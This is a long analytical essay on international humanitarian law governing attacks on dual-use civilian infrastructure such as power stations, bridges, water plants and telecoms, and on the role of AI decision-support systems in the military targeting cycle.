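# AI-assisted targeting and the legal status of dual-use civilian infrastructure

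## Dual-use infrastructure, the rules on attack, and what AI decision support does

Power stations, pumping stations, bridges and telephone exchanges usually serve both an army and a civilian population, so planners and military lawyers call them dual-use objects. A coalition led by the United States bombed Iraq's electricity network and bridges in 1991, and Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system repeatedly since 2022. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to a war may fight, determines when such attacks are lawful. Its main treaty rules on attack date from 1977 and contain nothing about software.

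Armed forces now use AI decision support systems (AI-DSS), which analyse data and make recommendations to the people who plan or approve attacks but do not release weapons themselves. Such a system might identify a substation in satellite images, rank it against other possible targets, or estimate how many people live nearby. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cites media reports that one AI-DSS, the Maven Smart System, was a key part of the fast American targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

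### What "dual-use" means in law

A power station is dual-use when its turbines power both an air-defence radar and a hospital. Similarly, a pumping station may supply a barracks and the surrounding town, a bridge may carry tanks and food lorries, and a telephone exchange may route military orders and ambulance calls.

*The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) sorts dual-use objects into three categories. The first is objects that by their nature serve both civilian and military purposes, such as roads and airports. The second is civilian buildings that an armed group has moved into, such as a block of flats with a weapons store in it. The third is civilian enterprises that help sustain an armed force, such as banks, bakeries, or oil wells whose revenue goes partly to fighters. Lawyers call objects in the third category "war-sustaining" and disagree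 about whether attacking them is lawful.

None of this sorting has legal force. Under IHL, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage at the time; every other object is civilian. For this reason, the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) calls the concept of dual-use misleading. The US military's Law of War Manual likewise has no intermediate category.

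A power station that meets the definition is a military objective even if most of its electricity goes to homes. The attacker must then take those homes into account when working out how to limit the harm and whether the harm is too great. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* states that loss of protection is not "a licence to attack".

### Three rules and their order

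Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Incidental harm is death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, from an attack directed at a military objective.

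Suppose an air force wants to disable a radar powered by a substation that also runs a town's water pumps. The planner first applies the rule of distinction. If the substation does not meet the definition of a military objective, the planner cannot target it, however little harm the strike would do. If it does, the planner turns to precautions and checks whether aircraft could instead hit the radar itself or the one line that feeds it, and whether a smaller weapon, or one that trips the equipment without burning it, would be enough. The proportionality judgment covers only the harm that remains after those choices.

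In practice the order is less strict. Verifying the target is a precaution, so precautions begin before the planner can determine whether the target is a military objective. They continue until the weapon lands, because the 1977 treaty requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

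Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expects, which may differ greatly from the harm that follows. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. If a careful staff finds no link between a substation and a town's waterworks, and the commander has good reason to rely on that finding, a strike on the substation may be lawful even though the town loses its water.

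### Whom the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. A legal judgment on strikes among those three states therefore cannot rest on the Protocol as a treaty.

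The legal analysis has to rest on customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation and that bind them even if they have not signed a treaty. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law treats the definition of a military objective as customary and therefore binding on every state, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) keeps a database of customary rules, which includes counterparts to the treaty rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists those customary rules next to the treaty articles.

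The United States accepts some of the Protocol's rules as customary law and disputes others. Its Law of War Manual closely follows the Protocol's definition of a military objective, according to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*. In 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual's guidance on cases of doubt. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that American forces must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The manual is guidance for the department's personnel, not a treaty, but the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes it as authoritative. American forces must therefore presume that a substation is protected unless information from an analyst or a program indicates that it serves the enemy's forces.

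### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organize the work of choosing and striking targets as a cycle of phases. The number of phases varies by country, but the work they cover is much the same. The American cycle, described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

In phase 1 the commander sets objectives and priorities, and decides who may approve what.

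In phase 2, target development, analysts divide a whole system, such as electric power, into components, individual targets and parts of targets. The doctrine's example of how systems depend on one another is a power network that runs the railways carrying an army's supplies. Analysts then assess how much each target matters and how easily it would fail, including how long repairs would take, how much spare capacity exists and what reserves the enemy holds. They gather these figures to judge the military effect, but the repair time of a power station is also roughly how long a town may go without electricity.

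Each nominated object gets an electronic folder and is added to a list of candidates once the folder holds enough data. Candidates can then go through two checks. In *vetting*, intelligence agencies review what the object is and what it does. In *validation*, a board or similar body confirms that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the force's rules of engagement. Every candidate goes through validation, but vetting is optional. The commander can request it when there is a high risk that analysts have misread the object, or when the object may be dual-use. The agencies' findings do not limit the commander's authority to strike.

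Hathaway and colleagues argue that the label "dual-use" appears to have cast suspicion on objects critical to civilian life and made armed forces more willing to attack them. In the vetting procedure, however, the label is a reason to give a target a second look. Both can be true, because the commander may skip the second look, which makes it a weak restraint, and the doctrine warns against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The article is suitably cautious in its claim about attitudes, which are hard to infer from a record of strikes.

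Validated targets go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted target list if there are conditions on attacking them. The doctrine's example of a restricted target is a set of mobile-phone towers that the enemy uses and that American forces may need for their own calls. A separate no-strike list holds protected objects, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, which forces may not attack unless someone formally changes their status.

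In phase 3, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects. This phase includes collateral damage estimation, the procedure for predicting incidental harm before a strike. Under the doctrine, they should also estimate higher-order effects. The examples given are diplomatic and public-relations trouble and the post-war cost of restoring damaged infrastructure, but not disease after the loss of clean water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the decision to strike must not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process".

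In phase 4, with the harm estimates available, the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritized list and assigns forces to it. If the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Phase 5 is the strike. Units plan the mission, confirm that the target is at the location listed in its folder and still matters, and attack. Some targets turn up too late for the full process, and the staff handles these through a compressed version called dynamic targeting. These can include fixed targets as well as moving ones. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of a bridge that ground commanders want destroyed at a set hour to trap an enemy column. If the column arrives early, someone has to decide at once whether to strike the bridge. The same general standards apply, but the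 staff may know less about the target at the time of the strike.

In phase 6 analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

Blanchard and Bruun use a condensed cycle of four phases. Set against the six American ones, the uses of AI-DSS that they describe fall roughly like this:

| Phase | Main legal question | Use of AI-DSS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | None yet about a particular object | Largely an aspiration; wargaming software may influence goals indirectly |
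| 2. Target development | Is this a military objective, and has anyone verified it? | Reported in use: nominating and ranking targets |
| 3. Weapon choice and harm estimate | Could another method do less harm, and how much harm would remain? | A company has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions; commentators suggest mapping critical infrastructure to improve estimates |
| 4. Approval | Is the remaining harm excessive? | None described for the approval itself, which draws on the products of phases 2 and 3 |
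| 5. Strike | Do the facts still hold? | Tracking targets, comparing courses of action, showing which weapons are available |
| 6. Assessment | What did the strike do? | Damage assessments and after-action reports |

The evidence behind the entries is uneven. Much of what the public knows about nomination comes from press reports on Gaza, and the entry on munitions comes from a firm's own advertising. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) usefully divides phase 2 further into software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. Intelligence software might label a building as a substation, while nomination software would propose attacking it.

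### AI-DSS and autonomous weapons

SIPRI notes that diplomats discussing military AI focused mostly on autonomous weapon systems for about a decade. Reported uses of AI decision support systems (AI-DSS), especially in Gaza and Ukraine, then drew their attention to these systems. Blanchard and Bruun explain how the two kinds of system differ.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It doesn't have to contain AI, and some definitions include landmines. It works only in the strike phase, where it carries out a decision that people have already made in general terms. An AI decision support system can work in nearly every phase of targeting, but its output has no effect until a person acts on it.

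An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one will attack it unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. The legal concern with the weapon is whether a judgment made before activation will still be right an hour later, while the concern with an AI-DSS is how far a person may rely on its output when making the judgment, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

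The line between an AI-DSS and an autonomous weapon can blur. The American Patriot air-defence system can fall on either side, depending on its setting. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage, and in automatic mode the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that an AI-DSS also effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its recommendations come so fast that operators approve them passively.

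For fixed infrastructure, decision support is probably more important than weapons that search for their targets. A power station does not move and its coordinates are easy to find, so an attacker has little need for such a weapon. It is harder to establish what the station does and for whom, which is part of phase 2.

Commentators disagree about how much it matters that software takes part in that work. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the view that such systems merely assist. Drawing on reports of Israeli operations since October 2023, they argue that these systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this may displace people from legally significant decisions. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE replies, in effect, that Israeli procedures confine AI to the early, intelligence-gathering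 stage, and that people, including legal advisers, then check the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. If those checks work as described, they answer only part of the objection, because the file on a target takes shape in the early stage, and a reviewer who has only the file can correct only the errors visible in it.

Such errors can be hard to see when the target is infrastructure. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and how. Analysts usually cannot observe the functional characteristics directly, and according to Air Force doctrine, working them out can involve speculation. A satellite can photograph a substation, but whether it feeds the radar, the waterworks or both has to be inferred. The substation's classification and the estimate of civilian harm both depend on that inference.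 The rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality are the same whether an analyst or a program makes it. The central question is whether people can still apply those rules properly as software plays a growing part in selecting the facts they see.

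## When power, water and communications facilities become lawful targets

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use" and attacking it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Meeting one requirement does not prove the other, so an analyst's finding that a substation feeds a radar may establish the contribution but not the advantage. Michael Schmitt, who served on an International Law Association study group on the conduct of hostilities, explains the definition in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer he wrote for Just Security in July 2026 as strikes on refineries, bridges and desalination plants multiplied in two wars.

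### Contribution to military action

Military action includes fighting and the supply work that makes fighting possible, so a railway or fuel depot far behind the front can count as contributing to it. The contribution need not be indispensable or direct. Casey Biggerstaff, an army officer who teaches law at West Point, calls the threshold "relatively low" in Articles of War's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). The object must still have a real link to the enemy's operations, and Schmitt rules out remote or speculative links.

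*Nature* refers to what an object inherently is. A warplane or an air-defence battery contributes to military action by nature, even when nobody is using it. Lawyers disagree about whether any infrastructure qualifies by nature. Yoram Dinstein included refineries, pipelines and even crude-oil fields, because modern armies depend on oil, and an expert manual on air and missile warfare suggests the same for main transport routes. According to Biggerstaff, the prevailing view is that oil installations qualify only through use or purpose. Schmitt takes that view of civilian infrastructure in general. The disagreement matters because an object's nature is permanent, whereas a refinery that qualifies by use can become civilian again when it stops supplying the army.

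*Location* refers to the military importance of the place where an object stands, *use* to its current function, and *purpose* to how the enemy intends to use it later.

Purpose is the easiest of these criteria to abuse because it concerns future use, which nobody can observe. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use, not merely that it could. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses the looser phrase "intended or possible use in the future", as Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights points out in an article for the Lieber Institute. Read literally, "possible" would cover nearly every bridge and generator in a country at war.

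Purpose can also cover more objects as a campaign goes on. A US Navy legal commentary quoted by Biggerstaff gives the example of bridges, where attacks on some make the enemy more likely to move its forces over the others. He applies the same reasoning to Russia's refineries, arguing that as Ukraine destroys the ones that supply the army, the case for striking the rest grows. Electricity networks are similar, because operators reroute power when a substation fails. Each strike can therefore help to justify the next, and only the requirement for evidence about the particular substation keeps the argument from extending to the whole grid.

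The share of an object's output that goes to civilians does not affect its status. But *The Wave of Russian Attacks on Ukraine's Power Infrastructures* (Capone, 2023) argues for a narrower test. In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), with help from military experts, drew up a list of military objectives that included gas and electricity plants only if they produced "mainly for military consumption". Earlier treaties and drafts that listed military objectives, from 1907, 1922 and 1954, did not mention power stations. A "mainly" test would cast serious doubt on whether many Ukrainian power stations are military objectives.

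This is more a proposal to change the law than a reading of it. Governments barely responded to the 1956 draft, the ICRC gave up on writing a list, and the 1977 definition does not contain the word "mainly". The test would also, awkwardly, make a radar's power supply nearly always immune, because a radar usually draws far less power than the town around it.

Another way to limit attacks is to ask how much of a facility counts as one object. If an army stores fuel in two tanks of a depot, only those two tanks can be military objectives, and the others remain civilian. A warehouse with military equipment in one corner is a harder case. Most lawyers treat a single physical structure as one object, so the whole warehouse becomes a military objective. A minority, including Schmitt, think the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. For a power station with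 separate generating halls, the same reasoning would require the attacker to find out which hall supplies a military base. Lawyers also disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of a single structure counts as incidental harm when assessing proportionality.

### A definite military advantage

The Law of War Manual explains that a "definite" military advantage is concrete and perceptible, not hypothetical or speculative. Biggerstaff notes that attackers may judge the advantage in the context of a wider operation and may count gains that build up gradually. Capone would raise the threshold to match the "concrete and direct" advantage that the proportionality rule requires. He also doubts that attacks on power systems bring the gains military doctrine has assumed, and cites another scholar's finding that there was little empirical evidence of an advantage from bombing Iraq's grid.

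The advantage gained from an attack must also be military. According to Schmitt, economic loss, low morale and pressure on a government to negotiate do not count. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission blurred this limit in a 2005 ruling on an air attack against an Eritrean power station, when it counted "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as an evident military advantage. Schmitt objects that this removes the word "military" from "military advantage". He seems right, because almost any sufficiently painful strike puts pressure on a government to stop fighting.

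Because the definition depends on the circumstances at the time, an object can lose its military status as well as gain it. Suppose a substation powers a radar in March and the army moves the radar in April. Unless there is good reason to expect that the army will use the substation again, it becomes a civilian object again. An analyst who relies on the March file after the move may recommend an unlawful attack, even though every entry was correct when written.

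For three common kinds of infrastructure, the requirements work out roughly as follows:

| | Substation | Bridge | Water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | No, because it supplies whoever is connected | No, on the prevailing view | No |
| Location | Rarely, for example if it blocks a route an army needs | Yes, if its loss would cut the enemy's supply route | Rarely, for example if it stands on ground that controls a crossing |
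| Use | Yes, if it feeds a radar or command post now | Yes, if military supplies are crossing it | Possibly, if it supplies a base or an arms factory |
| Purpose | Yes, with good evidence that the enemy will route military power through it | Yes, with good evidence that the enemy will move forces over it | Yes, with good evidence of planned military use |
| Definite advantage | Doubtful if the radar has generators that can replace the supply | Doubtful if the army has another crossing nearby | Doubtful if the base has its own wells or tankers |

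Like the substation, a telephone exchange can qualify by use while it carries military orders, but the advantage of destroying it is doubtful if the army can switch at once to its own radios. Article 54 gives the water plant extra protection even if it meets both requirements.

### Why "all power plants" cannot qualify

Knowing what class of infrastructure an object belongs to establishes only whether it is military by nature, and on the prevailing view it is not. Its location, use and purpose, and the military advantage of attacking it, depend on facts about that particular object at a particular time. Schmitt therefore insists that an attacker must assess each target, not a sector, an industry or a network. Software that recognizes a substation in a satellite image has identified its class but established little else that the law requires.

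Some governments justify strikes by citing the sector they affect. Hathaway and colleagues record that after Russia struck a power station in Kyiv in April 2024, Vladimir Putin said such attacks would affect Ukraine's military-industrial complex "in a very direct way". In that explanation, he did not identify a factory that the station supplied or an operation that its loss would hinder.

Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, raises the same problem. Ukrainian drones have struck more than twenty of its warehouses since mid-July 2026. President Zelensky said that the first ones hit supplied components for drone production and navigation equipment. If so, Schmitt argues, those warehouses met the contribution requirement. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, examines the later strikes in Articles of War's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting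 Law* (2026). Wildberries reportedly has about 200 large logistics sites, and a finding about one does not settle the status of another, although a body of verified cases can count as evidence. Khachatryan also points to Zelensky's description of the campaign as "long-range sanctions", since governments impose sanctions on companies and sectors, whereas targeting law applies to objects.

Khachatryan accepts that lawyers may sometimes assess the parts of an air-defence network together, because they work together to perform a military function. The warehouses share only an owner. An electricity grid falls between these cases because its parts depend on one another physically, but their shared function is to supply everyone with power. That dependence can help show that a particular substation matters to a particular base, but evidence of the connection is still needed. Former senior US military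 lawyers have argued similarly about Iran that individual components may qualify as lawful targets, but that attacking such infrastructure comprehensively would be clearly illegal.

Treating a whole class as targetable also creates a legal risk for commanders. Lattimer notes that the International Criminal Court has found that an attack can be a crime against civilians even if it also had a legitimate military target. In the case of General Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that apparently disproportionate attacks may support the inference that civilians were the real target. A commander who strikes everything labelled "dual-use" without assessing each target makes that inference easier.

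Governments sometimes defend attacks on civilian objects as retaliation. In October 2022 a Russian foreign-ministry official, speaking at the United Nations about American satellites, said that "quasi-civil infrastructure" might be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike. The Protocol forbids its parties, including Russia, to carry out reprisals against civilian objects. The United States disputes that this ban is customary law. Schmitt explains that even where the ban does not apply, only the state that suffered the original violation may retaliate, and only against the state responsible. It must first demand that the violation stop, give a warning and exhaust other means. The response must be proportionate and approved by a very senior authority. In his judgment, the exchanges of strikes between Iran and its enemies in 2026 have not met those conditions.

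### Cases of doubt

An analyst often cannot establish what a substation feeds. Article 52(3) of the Protocol partly addresses this problem. If there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing effectively to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The article's examples are places of worship, homes and schools. A village pumping station clearly resembles these, but a regional substation or a motorway bridge resembles them less, because an army may use it every day even in peacetime.

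The United States long rejected a legal presumption that persons or objects are civilian. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, denied that customary law contained one. According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the department had considered such a presumption neither legally necessary nor operationally advisable. The July 2023 revision reversed this position. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, along with a new subsection on feasible precautions to verify that an object is a military objective.

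The American presumption covers all persons and objects and is the starting point for every decision, while the Protocol's applies only in cases of doubt. But the American presumption gives way once the available information "indicates" a military objective, and that word does not specify how certain the commander must be. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the effect of the change depends on how decision-makers may overcome the presumption and how it interacts with unrevised sections of the manual. The definition of purpose is one such section, since the presumption will protect few substations if information about a possible future use is enough to displace it.

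Other critics thought the change went too far. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a post on a Duke University site, calls it a well-intentioned mistake that could endanger civilians and soldiers.

The July 2023 text, the third update since 2015, still appears to be current. The Department of Defense said at its release that it would keep updating the manual, but Khachatryan still cited the July 2023 version in late August 2026. The presumption remains in the manual, but fewer people are available to help commanders apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection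 Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's centre for protecting civilians. Only a minority of the centre's staff remained, and it had abandoned a database of records. It was also building an AI tool meant to make its work faster.

### Revenue and the war-sustaining dispute

A refinery that fuels tanks is a military objective by use, even if it also has other uses. The dispute over war-sustaining objects concerns those linked to the fighting only indirectly, usually through money, such as an oil terminal that supplies no fuel to an army but earns revenue that funds it.

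Hathaway and colleagues trace the development of the American position through several decades of official texts. In 1980 a US Air Force handbook allowed attacks on economic targets that give "only indirect support to enemy operations", if the support is effective and the attacker can foresee a definite military advantage. A navy handbook of 1989 accepted targets that "indirectly but effectively support and sustain" the enemy's ability to fight. Congress then used the phrase "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" in the Military Commissions Act of 2009, in place of the Protocol's "military action". The 2013 edition of the American joint targeting doctrine assumed that such attacks were lawful.

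From 2014 the Obama administration applied this approach to the Islamic State group. American forces struck banks and sites where the group collected, stored and distributed cash, as well as oil wells, refineries and tanker trucks. French, Russian and British leaders also defended attacks on the group's oil, arguing that oil sales financed it. The American view therefore had some support, but these leaders were defending attacks on an armed group that had seized an oil industry. Their governments would not necessarily accept attacks on a state's exports.

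The doctrine could matter for electricity because the Pentagon's manual lists power stations among its examples of economic objects that may be military objectives. If a power station supplies no base or arms factory but powers a smelter whose exports earn foreign currency, it would be a civilian object on the majority view but potentially a target on the American one.

Most states and experts reject the American reading. They argue from the text that income contributes to a state's resources and only later, if at all, to military action. The ICRC maintains that the drafters of Article 52 meant to exclude indirect contributions. Opponents also argue that the reading has no clear limit, because nearly every business pays taxes and so helps to finance a war. Expert groups that wrote manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace all considered and rejected the reading. Several NATO countries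 objected when the United States urged its allies to attack Afghan poppy production because the profits funded the insurgency. New Zealand's military manual once allowed attacks on economic targets that indirectly but effectively supported enemy operations, but the 2017 edition dropped the passage.

Defenders reply that the requirement of a definite advantage limits how far this reasoning extends. The main academic defence is Goodman's *The Obama Administration and Targeting “War-Sustaining” Objects in Noninternational Armed Conflict* (2017). As Hathaway and colleagues summarize it, an attacker could strike only sources of income that the enemy cannot easily replace and that the attacker can confidently trace to military action. A former Pentagon general counsel added that each further link in the causal chain makes a definite advantage less likely. Biggerstaff denies that the United States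 treats revenue-producing objects as targets in themselves. In his view, an attacker must be able to "follow the money" to military operations, and a rule that exports can never qualify would give them a special protection the treaty does not contain.

These replies narrow the doctrine, but they rely on evidence that is hard to get. Cash that an armed group keeps to pay its fighters is closely connected to military action. Export earnings pass through a state treasury, which can make up for lost revenue by cutting other spending and leaving the army's budget intact. Biggerstaff cites a Ukrainian security chief's estimate that oil provides around 90 percent of Russia's defence budget, and thinks such dependence makes it more likely that some export facilities qualify as military objectives. But the estimate covers the whole industry and doesn't show how much any one terminal contributes. He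 concedes that applying it to Ukraine's strikes is speculative, and he finds the legality of strikes made only to deny revenue too finely balanced to decide. Schmitt thinks the military advantage of such strikes depends too much on markets, budgets and procurement decisions to be definite.

Hathaway and colleagues also make a practical objection. They found that American strikes on oil, banking and manufacturing in Iraq and Syria crippled whole communities along with the Islamic State group. This is evidence of the harm the doctrine causes more than of what Article 52 means, but it suggests that the requirement of a definite advantage restrained attacks less than its defenders expected.

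### Water, food and the power behind them

Some objects keep special protection even when they meet the definition of a military objective. Article 54 of the Protocol prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also prohibits attacks on objects indispensable to civilians' survival, such as crops, drinking-water installations and irrigation works, if the specific purpose is to deny their value as sustenance to the population or to the enemy. This rule applies whatever the attacker's motive for denying sustenance, including when a town's water is cut off to make people leave rather than to kill them.

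There are two exceptions. An attacker may target supplies that sustain only the enemy's armed forces. It may also target an object that the enemy uses in direct support of military action in some way other than as sustenance, such as a water tower used as an observation post. Even then, the attack is unlawful if it may be expected to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move.

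When a pumping station supplies both a barracks and a town, the civilian share of its output does not affect its status under Article 52 but is decisive under Article 54. Because the station does not sustain soldiers alone, an attacker bound by Article 54 may not destroy it to deprive the barracks of drinking water.

Electricity is not on the article's list, but Capone argues that the list is only illustrative and that power for heating may belong on it, depending on the circumstances. Pumps and treatment works are useless without electricity. A UN commission of inquiry found that Russian attacks left entire regions without power or heating for parts of the winter, which impaired access to water, sanitation and healthcare. It also found that the attacks continued after this harm had become public. Capone thinks Russia probably wanted to deprive civilians of heat or even water.

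The requirement of a specific purpose limits this argument. If an air force hits a substation to switch off a radar and the town's water pumps also stop, its purpose was not to deny anyone water, although the loss still matters for proportionality. Repeated strikes after the harm is known are evidence, but not proof, of a different purpose. Capone also cites about eight million Ukrainian refugees across Europe in February 2023. That figure includes people who fled for any reason since the invasion a year earlier, so it does not measure how many left because of the power cuts.

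This protection applies less clearly to communications facilities. Armed Groups and International Law's *Applying a Systems Lens to Starvation as a Method of Warfare* (2026) distinguishes the physical infrastructure that delivers food and water, including power grids and water networks, from the systems that coordinate access to these supplies, including telecommunications and banking. Article 54 does not expressly cover the coordinating systems, even though a city may be unable to organize food deliveries without telephones or payments.

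The ICRC considers the protection in Article 54 generally customary, and Schmitt agrees. The United States accepts the ban on starving civilians but not every element of the article. This disagreement matters in the Gulf because Iran, which has attacked desalination plants in Kuwait, is not a party to the Protocol. Kuwait gets roughly 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination.

### Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

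Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack might release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. It addresses the danger of flooding or radiation, not the loss of electricity, so it does not protect an ordinary gas-fired power station, however many people depend on it. The article also covers military objectives at or near the protected works if attacking them could cause such a release.

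The exceptions are narrow. A nuclear power station loses the protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The same conditions apply to a dam or dyke, but the enemy must also be using it for something other than its normal function. The exception for nuclear stations will rarely apply, because an attacker can usually interrupt the supply at a substation or power line farther away. Doing so still requires care, because the reactor may depend on outside electricity for cooling.

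The article does not cover uranium enrichment plants or nuclear research facilities. As treaty law, it binds only parties to the Protocol, such as Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran are bound by a less demanding customary rule, which Schmitt describes as a duty of "particular care" when attacking dams, dykes and nuclear power stations.

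## How civilian losses from a dual-use strike are counted

Even when a power station or a block of flats meets the definition of a military objective, the attacker must judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The definition of incidental harm in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I does not list the loss of electricity, of the use of a bridge, or of homes in a building that fighters partly occupy. Lawyers disagree about whether such losses count when the power station, bridge or building is itself the target.

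### Damage to the target itself

On the *whole-object view*, damage to the target is never weighed as incidental harm. This view relies on the text, under which only damage to civilian objects counts. If a whole building is a military objective, no part of it is a civilian object.

In *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021), Michael Schmitt writes that the United States has long excluded damage to a dual-use object itself from the count of civilian losses. Israeli military lawyers told him that their forces hold the same view, although they count civilian property inside a building, such as furniture. Denmark's 2020 manual also excludes damage to the object if it is effectively indivisible. Israel and Denmark are both more restrictive in practice. Israeli forces try to spare the parts of a building that the enemy is not using, and Danish forces must count the civilian share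 of an object when it is particularly important to protected people. But these are policies, which a government can drop without changing its view of the law.

The dispute became prominent on 15 May 2021, when Israel destroyed the Jalaa tower, a 12-storey building in Gaza that contained flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. The Israeli military said that Hamas kept military assets there. Israel's ambassador in Washington later told the Associated Press that Hamas had been working on a way to disrupt Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. The occupants left after a one-hour warning, so the main civilian loss was the building itself. Mark Lattimer reports for the Lieber Institute that Israel considered the whole tower a military objective because Hamas used part of it, and therefore excluded the civilian offices from the proportionality judgment. The military also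 said that it could not have destroyed only the floors Hamas occupied.

The ICRC takes what may be called the *civilian-part view*. It agrees that the whole object is a military objective, but would still count harm to the part civilians occupy or to their use of it. Otherwise, it argues, a fairly minor military use could make the loss of everything else in a building irrelevant. At an expert meeting it convened in 2016, nearly all participants agreed that civilian use counts, and many thought the point uncontroversial. Some called this "internal proportionality", as opposed to "external proportionality", which concerns harm to people and objects other than the target.

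Legal authority for the civilian-part view is weaker than that agreement suggests. The ICRC cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2013 judgment on the Old Bridge in Mostar, which Croat forces destroyed in 1993. The trial judges found the bridge was a military objective but its destruction was disproportionate, because it cut off Muslim residents on one bank from food and medical supplies. On appeal in 2017, the tribunal declined to convict anyone for destroying the bridge and did not discuss whether the attack was disproportionate. Schmitt argues that the trial judges were in any case counting the danger to the residents rather than the loss of the bridge, and that the whole-object view also counts such danger.

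Lawyers also disagree about what military manuals show. Under the 2013 edition of the American targeting doctrine, planners were to balance the civilian need for a dual-use object, such as an electricity or telephone facility, against the military benefit of attacking it. The ICRC treats this as support for its view, while Schmitt thinks it refers to indirect harm to people and other objects. In *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (Articles of War, 2025), Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier cite American, British, Australian, New Zealand and Danish manuals that treat such objects as military objectives in their entirety. They infer that commanders who follow this approach need not count the lost civilian use. But the ICRC also accepts that the entire object is a military objective, so treating it as one does not by itself show which view a country holds.

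Schmitt has the better textual argument, because the ICRC has to count damage to part of something that it agrees is not a civilian object. He also warns that the ICRC's view could encourage fighters to hide in large buildings full of civilians. But he concedes that treating the whole object as military can permit an attack whose harm to civilians far outweighs its military value, which is the result the proportionality rule is meant to prevent. Hathaway and colleagues think the best reading of existing law is that damage to the civilian part counts, but they want states to confirm this because influential governments disagree.

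Schmitt takes the minority view. If a warehouse has military equipment in one corner, he argues, the rest stays civilian as long as the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. Otherwise the whole building is the target. Critics object that this would restrict forces with precise weapons more than forces without them. He replies that the duty to take feasible precautions already has this effect. In 2021 he knew of no state that had adopted his approach.

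### Thirty flats and a power station

Suppose a building has thirty flats and fighters store weapons in one of them. An air force plans to demolish the whole building and expects the residents to leave after a warning.

On the whole-object view, the planner does not count the loss of the other 29 flats as civilian damage. The planner does count harm to anyone likely to stay behind, and damage to the families' belongings and neighbouring buildings. If everyone leaves, there may be little civilian loss to weigh against the military advantage of destroying even a small store.

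On the civilian-part view, the planner must count the loss of 29 homes. Only the destruction of the weapons, not of the building, counts as military advantage. The loss of the homes could well be excessive if the store holds a few rifles, but may not be if it holds rockets that fighters are about to launch.

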